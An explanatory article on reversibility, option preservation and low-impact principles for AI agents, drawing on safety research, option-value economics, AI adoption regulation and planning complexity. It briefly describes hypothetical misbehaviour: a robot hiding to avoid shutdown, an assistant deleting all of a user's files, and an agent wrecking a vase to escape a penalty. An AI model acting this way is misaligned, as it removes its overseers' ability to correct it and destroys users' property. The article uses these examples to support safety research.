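# Reversibility and option preservation as safety principles for AI: defining irreversible actions and measuring lost choices

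## What does it mean for an AI system to keep its actions reversible and its options open?

Reversibility and option preservation are related safety principles for AI systems that act on their surroundings, such as robots and software agents. An action is reversible if someone can later restore the earlier situation, or one that counts as equivalent, within stated limits of cost, time and authority. Option preservation means acting so that a wide or valuable range of outcomes stays within reach, whether or not the starting point does. Both principles address the risk that the people who build or instruct a system will give it the wrong goal and find out only after it has acted.

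### Why fixing the goal is not always enough

Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The designers must specify what earns the reward, and they easily leave things out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way, and if knocking it over saves the robot even a moment, doing so earns the highest reward. The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they would also need penalties for damage to walls and electrical sockets, and a complete list may not be feasible. In practice, designers rewrite the reward several times, and even then they have no guarantee about situations the agent has not yet met (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021,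 *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*).

Revising the reward in this way works only if the agent's mistakes can be undone. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a repeated game between designers and agent. In each round, the designers supply a reward, the agent carries out a plan that scores well under it, and the designers correct the reward after seeing what went wrong. The aim is to keep regret low over the whole game, where regret is the gap between what the agent achieved on the correct goal and the best it could have achieved. The paper gives the example of a robot assistant in a factory. If a faulty reward sends the robot to the wrong place, the designers can fix the reward and little is lost. If it leads the robot to break an expensive machine, they can fix the reward just as quickly, but that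 does not repair the machine.

An agent that may have the wrong goal should avoid actions that would put the right goal out of reach. Nobody yet knows what the right goal is, but Turner and colleagues argue that most goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a damaged machine hinders production of every kind of widget it could have made. An agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will therefore often stay able to pursue the right one, even if it doesn't know which one that is.

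This is a claim about how goals are related in a given environment, and it could be false. Turner and colleagues found some support for it in small simulated grid worlds, where protecting the agent's ability to pursue just five randomly generated goals was enough to make it behave cautiously. They reason that if goals were mostly unrelated, a designer would have to generate an enormous number to find one that discouraged side effects (changes the task did not require). Results from such small grids are weak evidence about an office, where the goal that matters may depend on a file that no other goal depends on.

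The designers must also be able to deliver the correction. Turner and colleagues imagine a factory robot that hides to avoid being shut down. Its own abilities are intact, but its designers can no longer redirect it. In *Claude's Constitution*, which the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that because training is imperfect, any given version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to be able to find and correct these before they do damage. Stopping an agent does not undo damage it has already done, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) extends the requirement to an agent's effects. Its principle of interruptibility covers pausing, redirecting and stopping an agent as well as reversing what it does, and it makes whoever controls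 the agent's working environment responsible for reverting the effects when necessary.

Keeping options open involves tradeoffs. *SIGMA* (2026), which concerns training models from a written specification, includes a principle that a model should accept a worse expected outcome in return for less variance when an action might be irreversible. The stated reason is that people can usually return to a missed opportunity but cannot recover from a catastrophic error. The qualifier "usually" matters because some opportunities expire.

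### States, policies and what is within reach

Discussions of reversibility share a few terms, which *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines in their usual mathematical form. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, within the distinctions the model makes. If the model doesn't represent a vase, for example, breaking the vase doesn't change the state. An *action* takes the agent from one state to the next, sometimes with an element of chance. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, and a *reward* is the number the agent receives for taking an action in a state. The paper also includes an action of doing nothing, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step.

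State B is *reachable* from state A if some policy leads from A to B. When outcomes are partly random, reachability is the probability of ever getting to B under the policy that makes this most likely. In a stricter version, a state also counts as less reachable the longer it takes to get there. Neither version depends on the reward for the agent's task, so reachability covers everything the agent could bring about, including outcomes that its current reward gives it no reason to seek.

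In a small example, an agent has to tidy a folder, and the model of the folder has only five states.

| State | What the folder holds | Direct moves to other states | States within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The original and a working copy | B, C, E | A, B, C, D, E |
| B | The original, with the working copy archived | A | A, B, C, D, E |
| C | A summary; the original is deleted | D, E | C, D, E |
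| D | The summary, reformatted | C | C, D, E |
| E | Nothing; the folder is wiped | None | E |

Every state is reachable from itself, because the agent can always stay put. The agent can reach all five states from either A or B, although some routes from B are longer. Getting from B to D, for example, takes three moves, through A and C. Deleting the original cuts the number of reachable states from five to three, and wiping the folder cuts it to one.

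Archiving the working copy (A to B) is reversible because the agent can bring the copy back. Moving from A to C is irreversible because no sequence of moves leads from C to A. Moving from C to D is reversible. Reversibility is a property of a particular move, and it means only that the agent can return to the state where that move began. An agent that has deleted the original can therefore reformat the summary and restore the old format any number of times without getting closer to recovering the original.

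The same folder illustrates the argument from correction. Suppose the designers reward the agent for leaving as few files as possible. The best policy is then to go straight to E. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes a similar mistake, in which a user asks an assistant to clean up a desktop and it deletes all the files. Now suppose the designers learn that the user needed the original, and they change the reward so that the agent earns it only in A and B. An agent that had only archived the working copy is already in one of those states, but an agent in C, D or E cannot earn the new reward under any policy. If the user had instead needed only a readable summary, an agent in C would have been fine, an agent in A could have reached C in one move, and an agent in E would still have failed. An agent that waits in A can satisfy any correction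 that the five states can express.

### Returning, keeping options and changing little

A third idea, low impact, is often discussed alongside these two. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, informally define a low-impact action as one that makes little difference to the world compared with what would otherwise have happened. To apply this definition, an agent needs a default world for comparison, a measure of difference and a way to predict the effects of its action. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use a default world in which the AI was never successfully switched on. They hoped that a powerful system with a carelessly chosen goal, such as making paperclips, would then make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave things alone.

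In many ordinary cases, the three ideas lead to the same choice. An agent that leaves the vase standing has changed little, can return to where it was, and has kept open every plan that involves the vase. But in other cases an action can satisfy any one of the ideas while failing another.

An agent can have as many options as before and still be unable to return to its starting point. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a conveyor belt carrying a dish of sushi in a restaurant. If an agent gets rid of the sushi and puts a vase on the belt, it may be able to reach just as many states as before, so a count of options would show no loss, even though none of those states contains the sushi. The folder example is the opposite case, because few options remain but the move from C to D is fully reversible.

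A small change can rule out many outcomes. The AI laboratory DeepMind (2017) built a grid puzzle in which a box blocks an agent's route to a goal, and the agent can push the box either down or to the right. Both pushes move the box one square, so a measure based only on distance moved would score them the same. But pushing the box down traps it in a corner for good, which rules out every future in which the box is anywhere else. DeepMind's researchers want the agent to push the box right, even though that route is longer, because the agent can still move the box back.

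A reversible action can have a high impact, and an irreversible action can have a low one. Amodei and colleagues mention a button that cuts the electricity to a million homes. If a second press restores the current, the state of the grid is recoverable, but a million households have still gone without power. Conversely, Armstrong and Levinstein point out that every action or inaction alters the future "subtly but irreversibly", if only in the arrangement of particles. Making breakfast is low-impact in any sense that people care about, but nobody can restore the atoms to their places. A literal rule against irreversible actions would therefore forbid everything, including doing nothing.

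None of the three is the same as avoiding harm, either. Lindner and colleagues stress that side effects can be neutral or even welcome, and some tasks require an irreversible action. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent crossing a room can walk around the vase, which takes a little longer, but an agent asked for an omelette has to break eggs. A strict ban on making the starting state unreachable would rule out the omelette however much anyone wanted it, so they prefer a penalty that a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh. But Amodei and colleagues warn that penalties can also cause damage, since an agent penalised for having influence over its surroundings might destroy a vase to get rid of the option of breaking it later.

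### What a definition has to settle

Whether an action counts as reversible depends on several choices, starting with what must be restored. DeepMind's researchers called the rightward push of the box reversible. Krakovna and colleagues call both pushes in the same puzzle irreversible, because an agent that returns the box to its square ends up on the other side of it, so the exact starting state never recurs. The disagreement is over whether the agent's own position must also be restored.

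The result of an action also has to be compared with some baseline. Suppose the sushi on the belt is about to reach a customer who will eat it, which is irreversible. An agent that must keep the world as it found it has a reason to take the dish away, but an agent judged against what would have happened without it does not. The choice of baseline also affects how serious a deletion is. If an agent deletes the original file at noon and a scheduled clean-up would have deleted it that night, the user has lost a file compared with that morning's folder, but only an afternoon's access compared with what would have happened anyway.

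Whether an action can be reversed also depends on who is trying to undo it. From C the agent has no way back to A, but an administrator with a backup might have one. In *Can You Undo It?*, a study of software agents, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the party responsible must already have the power to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. An activity log may meet only the first condition. If the agent emailed the summary to a client before someone recovered the original, the third condition fails because the client has read the summary, even though the folder has been restored.

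Reversibility can be treated as a matter of degree. In a 2017 post about strategic choices facing the effective altruism movement, Garfinkel and a co-author defined the reversibility of leaving one state for another as the reciprocal of the direct cost of returning. Dyeing a white cloth black is easy, but making it white again takes much more work, so the dyeing has low reversibility even though it can be undone. If return is impossible, the direct cost is infinite and reversibility is zero. The direct cost includes only the work of switching back. It leaves out what people lost while in the wrong state, which is most of the harm to the million dark households.

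Last, the party that benefits from a recovery, or from options being kept open, may not be the one that bears the loss. Waghmare and Sufi note that restoring a saved copy of a file can erase work that a colleague has added since. The file is then as it was before the agent touched it, but the colleague is worse off than if nobody had restored it. The robot that hides from shutdown likewise keeps its own options open by taking away its designers' option to turn it off.

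## When is keeping options open worth what it costs?

Keeping an option open usually means giving something up, if only the benefit of acting sooner. In the 1970s, economists who studied land development worked out how to weigh that loss against the advantage of deciding later with better information. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness that people could develop but not restore, and whose future value to them was uncertain. They concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict development to some extent. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both arguments apply even to a planner who cares only about the average outcome.

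### Deciding after learning

Suppose a planner must choose whether to develop a valley now or preserve it. Developing it now yields 1 immediately and 4 later, for a total of 5, and cannot be undone. Preserving it yields nothing now. Later, the planner will learn whether the preserved valley is worth 10 or 0, which are equally likely, and can still develop it then for a payoff of 4.

If the planner learns nothing in the meantime, the later choice is between keeping the valley, which is worth 5 on average, and developing it for a certain 4. The planner keeps it, so preserving is worth 5, the same as developing now. If the planner first finds out what the valley is worth, the planner keeps it if it is worth 10 and develops it for 4 if it is worthless. Preserving is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

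| Choice now | What the planner learns before choosing again | Total if the valley proves worth 10 | Total if it proves worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop | Makes no difference | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Preserve | Nothing | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Preserve | The valley's true worth | 10 | 4 | 7 |

The difference between the last two rows is 2. This is the *quasi-option value* of preserving the valley, meaning the extra expected value of keeping the choice open that comes from learning more before making it. If P is the uncertain value of preservation and D is the value of developing later, the general formula for this kind of choice is

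quasi-option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], D),

where E stands for the average over what might happen. The first term is the average result of choosing after finding out P, and the second is the result of choosing on the basis of averages alone. The first can never be smaller, because a planner who knows P can always make the same choice as one who doesn't.

Henry proved that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible action too often. Suppose developing the valley now yields 2 immediately instead of 1. Using averages, the planner values developing at 6 and preserving at 5, and so develops. But preserving is worth 7 if the planner will learn the valley's value in time. The planner makes the same mistake whenever the immediate yield is between 1 and 3. Above 3, developing now is the right choice even when the value of learning is included.

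The value of 2 depends on learning something useful. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* points out that delay gains nothing if ignorance is permanent. Learning is also worthless if it could not change the decision. If the preserved valley were going to be worth either 10 or 5, the planner would preserve it in both cases, so finding out which was true would add nothing. Information can also be too unreliable to help. If a forecast of the valley's worth is right with probability a, a planner who follows it gets 5a + 2 on average, which is more than the 5 from simply preserving the valley only if a is greater than 0.6. A planner with a less reliable forecast does better to ignore it and preserve the valley.

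The information must also reach someone who will act on it. If a later official preserves the valley regardless of the evidence, preserving it now is worth only 5. If the official always develops it, preserving it now is worth 4, which is less than developing today because the planner has given up the immediate benefit for nothing. Similarly, an AI agent gains nothing by leaving a decision open for users who approve every request without reading it.

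### Other meanings of option value

People may be willing to pay to keep a park open in case they want to go one day, even if they have never visited it. Economists call this "option value" too, although it involves no learning. In lecture slides, Zhao describes one reading of it as a risk premium, the difference between what someone would pay in advance for access and the average benefit they expect from it. If a person expects $20 of benefit on average but would pay $25 to be sure of access, the premium is $5. Unlike quasi-option value, this premium depends on the person's attitude to risk and can be negative.

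AI developers can be cautious because they are averse to risk or because they expect to learn something later. The SIGMA principle that a model should accept a worse average outcome in exchange for less variance is a form of risk aversion, so it would apply even if nobody expected to learn anything. Developers who are indifferent to risk would still have a reason for caution if they might later learn that the reward is faulty and need to correct it.

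In finance, an option is a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell an asset later at an agreed price. A firm that can build a factory now or next year has a similar opportunity, which economists call a real option. *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the value of this option, which Dixit and Pindyck had analysed for business investment, relates to quasi-option value. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes quasi-option value, which is what learning adds once the planner has decided to preserve, from real-options value, which is the net gain from being able to postpone the decision. In the original valley, both are 2. If the immediate yield from developing rises to 2, the quasi-option value is still 2, but being able to postpone is worth only 1 because the planner could have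 had 6 by developing at once.

A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting. It also differs from the value of information in the whole decision problem, although Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that one bounds the other. If developing the valley yielded 4 immediately, for a total of 8, the planner would develop it whether or not a forecast was coming. The forecast would be worth nothing, yet the quasi-option value of preserving the valley would still be 2.

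### Where the argument fails

The result is most secure when the irreversible choice is all or nothing. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) compares decision-makers who start with the same beliefs but expect different amounts of information before their second decision. One source of information counts as better than another if every possible user would do at least as well with it. Better information can raise the value of staying flexible, but it doesn't help someone who has already committed. So if a planner who expects poor information prefers to stay flexible, a planner who expects better information will too.

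Epstein extends the result to a planner who can pave over any share of a region's farmland to build highways. The planner should pave less now when better information is coming. An extra hectare of farmland makes a difference later only if the planner then wants to keep every hectare that is left. Otherwise the planner can pave the surplus, so the extra hectare can help later but cannot hurt.

Other choices don't have this one-sided structure. Epstein's general test is based on how the benefit of leaving slightly more flexibility changes with the planner's later beliefs. Better information favours more flexibility if that benefit is a convex function of those beliefs (higher on average when beliefs spread out than when they stay at their mean), and less flexibility if it is concave. If it is neither, the effect depends on the details of the information.

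The effect can reverse when people decide how much to save. Spending is irreversible, so a person who will soon learn which investments pay well has a reason to save more until then. But they also have a reason to save less, because they will invest better once they know and so expect to be better off. In Epstein's model, people who expect better information save more if their coefficient of risk aversion is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

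A firm that expects to learn more later can also have a reason to commit more now. Suppose it must make an irreversible purchase of machines now but can hire workers later, after learning something about the price its product will fetch. If workers can easily replace machines, the firm orders fewer machines and waits. If they can't, it may order more, because it would need the machines to take advantage of a high price.

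Later work has shortened the list of exceptions. *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* presents analytical and numerical results suggesting that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, including in some cases where the benefits in one period depend on choices made in another. The effect still fails when people are very reluctant to trade consumption now for consumption later. That fits Epstein's savers, since a high coefficient in his model means the same reluctance. The case for waiting carries over well to an agent deciding whether to delete a file, because that decision is close to Epstein's all-or-nothing choice. It is weaker for an agent deciding how much of a budget to spend this month, who faces the saver's choice.

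Prevention can be irreversible too. Suppose the preserved valley is at risk of fire, and a firebreak costs 1, which the planner cannot recover. A planner who builds it now pays 1 whether or not the valley proves valuable, so preserving is worth 7 − 1 = 6. A planner who waits pays for the firebreak only if the valley proves to be worth 10, so preserving is worth 6.5 if no fire comes first. A fire would leave only the 4 from later development. If the chance of an early fire is f, waiting is worth 6.5 − 2.5f, so the planner should build the firebreak now only if f is above 20 percent.

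Climate policy has this structure on a much larger scale. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, and investments in cutting emissions are also hard to recover. In a stylised climate model, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be the best policy if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. If learning is slow and the climate could soon pass a tipping point, acting early is better. Both waiting and acting early involve irreversible losses, so showing that one of them does is not enough to reject it.

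The argument also assumes that information will arrive whatever the planner does. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers the opposite case, where only an irreversible commitment produces new information, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. The reason to wait can then disappear, because a planner who waits learns nothing new. Much of the disagreement about how fast to adopt AI is about which case is closer to the truth.

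### Models of AI adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. At some point, the new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". If that happens, each sector already using it may be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, for example, that once secondary schools use language models, it may be impossible to withdraw them even if it becomes clear that they harm learning. In the model, society learns about the risk of disaster only as time passes. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, and the number of sectors using the technology does not affect how fast society learns.

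A planner in this model should switch sector i to the new technology when

α<sub>i</sub>Q<sub>N</sub> − Q<sub>O</sub> > μλη<sub>i</sub> [Q<sub>O</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (δ<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>i</sub>)Q<sub>N</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)].

The left side is the sector's immediate gain in output. Q<sub>N</sub> and Q<sub>O</sub> are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α<sub>i</sub> is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. Here μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and η<sub>i</sub> is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The loss itself, in brackets, is all the output the old technology would have produced plus all the damage from the new one in excess of its output. Damage per unit of quality is δ<sub>i</sub>, g<sub>O</sub> and g<sub>N</sub> are the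 two growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the formula with a 20 percent initial probability that a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives after 20 years on average, and each sector has a 50 percent chance of getting stuck with the new technology. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If no disaster has occurred, the probability that one is coming falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. Adoption is therefore slow at first and then speeds up. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent.

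The paper's most surprising result is that a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly. One reason is that damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. Another is that when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up little by comparison. The result depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth means adoption should be faster, though still gradual.

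These dates depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20 percent figure by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, to allow for lesser harms. They also assume the two technologies start out equally good, so early adopters gain almost nothing. With their numbers, the formula keeps every sector on the old technology for about 18 years in the slow-growth case and nine in the fast-growth case. If the new technology were much better from the start, the immediate gain would be larger and some sectors could switch sooner.

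Unregulated firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, with higher rates where firms are more likely to get stuck with the technology. A single tax for all sectors may not work, since it cannot change the order in which they adopt, and the sectors that are riskiest for society may be the least risky for the firms in them. Social media companies, for instance, might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that temporarily barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology would be better than no regulation.

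The main reply comes from Gans (2025), who argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that if regulators find out about harms only through real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, add that his conclusion applies when adoption is reversible. Gans therefore differs from Acemoglu and Lensman more in his assumptions than in his economics. They assume that people learn without using the technology and can get stuck with it, while he assumes that people learn by using it and can stop. Acemoglu and Lensman do mention that early use might help people learn, and they leave experiments in a few sectors to future work.

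Guerreiro and colleagues model a way to learn from an AI system's use while limiting the damage. A regulator first decides whether a developer may release the system immediately or must test it on a limited group of users. After seeing the results, the regulator allows a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. This works better than a tax when developers are more optimistic about the risks than everyone else, because the right tax would depend on each developer's optimism, which regulators can't observe. They cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of a limited trial. Such a trial preserves the option to withdraw only if the developer keeps control of the model, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

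*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. A firm decides how far to scale it up and cannot scale it back down. Scaling up reveals information, and so does waiting, because some side effects take years to appear. The firm is more willing to take risks than society would like, because it escapes some of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains. The regulator therefore limits the scale in each period and revises the limit as information arrives.

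The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose if it were scaling the technology itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this limit gives society the best guaranteed outcome, whatever extra information the firm has and for a broad class of risk-loving preferences the firm might hold. If the firm goes more slowly than the limit, society does at least as well on average as it would at the limit. When there are finitely many possible scales, this limit is also the only policy with the same guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later. The proof doesn't establish where the limit should be for any actual AI system, which depends on how harmful the technology could be and how quickly people would find out.

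A single firm deciding whether to adopt AI has a similar choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares deploying a system now, at a cost the firm cannot recover, with waiting for the technology to improve. It treats a small pilot project as a middle option that lets the firm learn how AI works in its own business without fully committing. A firm that only waits keeps its later choice open but learns nothing about its own use of the technology, so uncertainty can be a reason to spend some money now as well as a reason to hold back.

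### Objections to keeping options open

Waiting can close options too. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay often reduces an action's benefits gradually and sometimes removes the chance to act. If the planner could develop the valley only now, preserving it would be worth 5 even with perfect information, because learning later that the valley was worthless would not help. An AI agent that waits for approval to pay a bill can likewise miss the deadline. Even the threat of future rules can do harm. Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after it appeared that product liability might be extended. Waiting should therefore face the same test as acting. The planner has to ask what each choice closes off, how likely anyone is to want it later, and what they will have learned by then.

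Another objection is that some commitments are valuable because nobody can go back on them. For example, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* notes that firms are especially sensitive to risk when they cannot recover their investments, so stable and credible policy may encourage investment more than tax incentives do. A government that keeps the option of changing its rules therefore gives firms a reason not to invest.

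In the valley example, a binding promise never to develop would normally be a mistake, since the promise is worth 5 on average and keeping the choice open is worth 7. But suppose that hotel owners will build there only if they are certain the valley will stay wild, and that their hotels would add 3 to its value. The promise is then worth 8, so the planner should make it. More generally, the promise makes sense if it changes other people's behaviour in ways worth more than 2. A planner therefore has to weigh the quasi-option value lost by committing against the benefits of commitment. The basic argument leaves out those benefits because it assumes the world doesn't react to the planner's choice.

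Some options are also better closed. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Hardly anyone regrets losing the option of living with the disease. A rule that counted every reachable future equally would treat eradication as a loss. Quasi-option value does not, because an option adds nothing to the formula if a well-informed planner would always pick something better. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold samples of the virus, and governments have argued for decades about whether to destroy them. Whether the samples are worth keeping depends on who might use them, since researchers might learn something useful from them but someone could also release the virus, by accident or on purpose.

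The hardest objection is that the people who choose later may choose worse. Suppose the planner's successor knows exactly what the valley is worth but makes the right choice only with probability r. Preserving is then worth 5r + 2, the same formula as for the unreliable forecast. But the planner usually can't disregard a bad successor the way they could a bad forecast, so if r is below 0.6, they do better to develop the valley immediately. Similarly, it makes sense for an AI agent to leave irreversible decisions to people only if those people are likely enough to choose well, and an agent that is wrong about what people want may also be wrong about how well they choose.

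The stakes are highest in arguments about existential risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would be one such catastrophe, because people could no longer learn what is valuable or choose their future. *Option value: an introductory guide* lists reducing existential risk among the causes that people have used option value to defend. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people may be deeply confused about what is ultimately valuable, so they should preserve and improve humanity's ability to recognise it and steer towards it. Ord proposes that once humanity is reasonably safe, it should spend a long period reflecting on what kind of future it wants before doing anything irrevocable.

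One version of this argument, meant for people who fear that the future will be bad, is that future people could still end a bad future, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. That option has value only if people in at least some bad futures would use it. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and ending it is worth 0. If people would always end a bad future, survival is worth 5 on average. But a future might be bad because those in control of it are cruel or indifferent, and they would have no wish to end it. If that were true of every bad future, survival would be worth 0 on average, the same as extinction. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* states the general condition that delay can be better than acting now only if people expect to make a better-informed decision later or expect the action itself to become more beneficial.

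The objection is weaker if bad futures mostly come from mistakes that people would want to correct once they noticed them. Bostrom's version already allows for some of this, because he wants future people to have power and be inclined to use it wisely. But this makes option value a less independent reason for preventing extinction than it first appears. The option's value depends on how good future people's judgement will be and whether those with good judgement will be in charge, and pessimists about the future already doubt both.

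## When does an action formally count as irreversible?

The economic models start with a choice already labeled irreversible, but an agent with thousands of possible actions has to work out whether each one is. The most exact definitions come from automated planning, a branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal. Planning researchers study reversibility because some actions lead to dead ends, states from which the goal can't be reached. A reversible action can't lead to a dead end unless the agent was already in one.

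A planning model describes a state by giving a value to every variable, such as the location of each truck and package. An action has preconditions, the values that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the values it sets. An action that leads from state s to state s′ is reversible from s if some sequence of further actions leads from s′ back to s. Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008), in *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, call such a sequence a reverse plan.

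### Which starting states, and how many plans

An action may be reversible from one state but not another, and different starting states may need different reverse plans. In *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021) call an action *universally* reversible if it can be undone whichever state the agent takes it in. They call it *uniformly* reversible over a set of states if the same reverse plan works for all of them.

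In one example, trucks carry packages along one-way roads. If roads run from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, a truck that has driven from A to B can return through C. This route works wherever the packages are, so the move is both universally and uniformly reversible. If each location has room for only one truck, the route works only when C is free, and the move is still uniformly reversible over those states.

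An action can also be universally reversible without being uniformly reversible. Suppose a command turns a lamp off and works whether or not the lamp was on. If the lamp was on, turning it on again restores the earlier state, and if it was off, nothing needs to be done. No single plan works for both cases, because the lamp ends up off either way. Similarly, a draft that has been saved over can be restored by retyping it, but only by someone who knows the old text. Universal reversibility may therefore be of little practical use if the right plan depends on a past that nobody recorded. Waghmare and Sufi address this problem by requiring that a full record of the earlier state exist.

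Chrpa and colleagues show that a program can test for a universal and uniform reverse plan using only a small part of the model. An action that overwrites a variable without first checking its value, as the lamp command does, always fails the test. For other actions, a reverse plan that works from every starting state can involve only the variables in the action's preconditions. When the roads have no limit on traffic, the program needs only the truck's position to test its move from A to B. If there is no way back even in this simplified model, the move is universally irreversible, which means there is no way back from any state in which the agent could make it.

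Whether many actions are reversible depends on the state in which they are taken. A robot that rolls down a ramp may be able to climb back only if its battery is well charged. With a single label for the action, the robot would either avoid the ramp unnecessarily when its battery is full or risk getting stuck when it is low, so reversibility has to be judged for the robot's current state.

### How hard it is to check

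The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. A system with 300 yes-or-no variables has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, too many for any program to examine one by one.

Better methods help only up to a point, because Eiter and colleagues found that finding reverse plans is intractable in general. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* that deciding whether an action is reversible is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as planning itself. A computer can solve the problem with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the description, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

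Checking whether an action is reversible is at least as hard as planning. Suppose we add a blank state and two actions to any planning problem. The first action leads from the blank state to the problem's starting point, and the second leads from the goal back to the blank state. The agent can undo the first action only by reaching the goal and then taking the second. A program that could always tell whether the first action was reversible could therefore tell whether any planning problem has a solution.

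Checking reversibility remains hard even when only short reverse plans are considered. Morak and colleagues found that it is harder than ordinary planning when both are limited to plans of polynomial length. A reverse plan may have to work from a great many starting states, rather than the single one an ordinary plan starts from.

Actions in real software are usually templates, such as "delete file X", that apply to whatever objects exist. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues proved in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (2026) that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a template is reversible, because the condition that picks out the starting states can be an arbitrary logical formula. If the set of objects is fixed, the problem becomes decidable but may need exponential memory. Requiring one plan that works from every starting state makes the problem easier, so that it is PSPACE-complete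 again.

These results describe the worst case. Many individual actions are easy to check, such as loading a package that the agent can immediately unload. For a large system, designers can use quick tests that are never wrong but are sometimes inconclusive. When a test is inconclusive, a cautious agent has to treat the action as irreversible, even though it may not be. Designers can also do much of the computation in advance. Eiter and colleagues compile a library of reverse plans before the agent starts, and in some cases the agent can then find the plan it needs in time proportional to the size of the problem.

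### When an action can turn out in several ways

The definitions so far assume that each action has only one possible result. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) extends them to actions whose outcome is uncertain. Recovery then requires a policy instead of a fixed sequence of actions, because the right next step depends on what has happened. An action is *weakly* reversible if recovery is possible after each of its outcomes, and *strongly* reversible if recovery is certain to succeed eventually.

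In their example, someone airs a room by opening the window and the door. Closing the window in a draught may break it, and nobody in the model can mend it, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. If closing the window is safe once the door is shut, the person can shut the door first, trying again whenever it fails to shut. Airing a room that started with both closed is then strongly reversible.

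This conclusion depends on what planning researchers call the fairness assumption, which is that if an agent keeps repeating an action, each possible outcome will eventually occur. If the door is jammed and will never shut, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer holds.

An action can be weakly reversible even when an attempt to undo it is unlikely to succeed. Med and colleagues imagine a machine that sets all the pins in a bowling alley upright. Resetting the pins is weakly reversible because rolling a ball could knock over exactly the pins that were down before, although few bowlers could do this on demand.

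By contrast, an action is irreversible if even one of its possible outcomes cannot be undone. Closing a window in a draught counts as irreversible because the window may break, even though the person could reopen it if it closed safely. The definition does not depend on how likely the window is to break.

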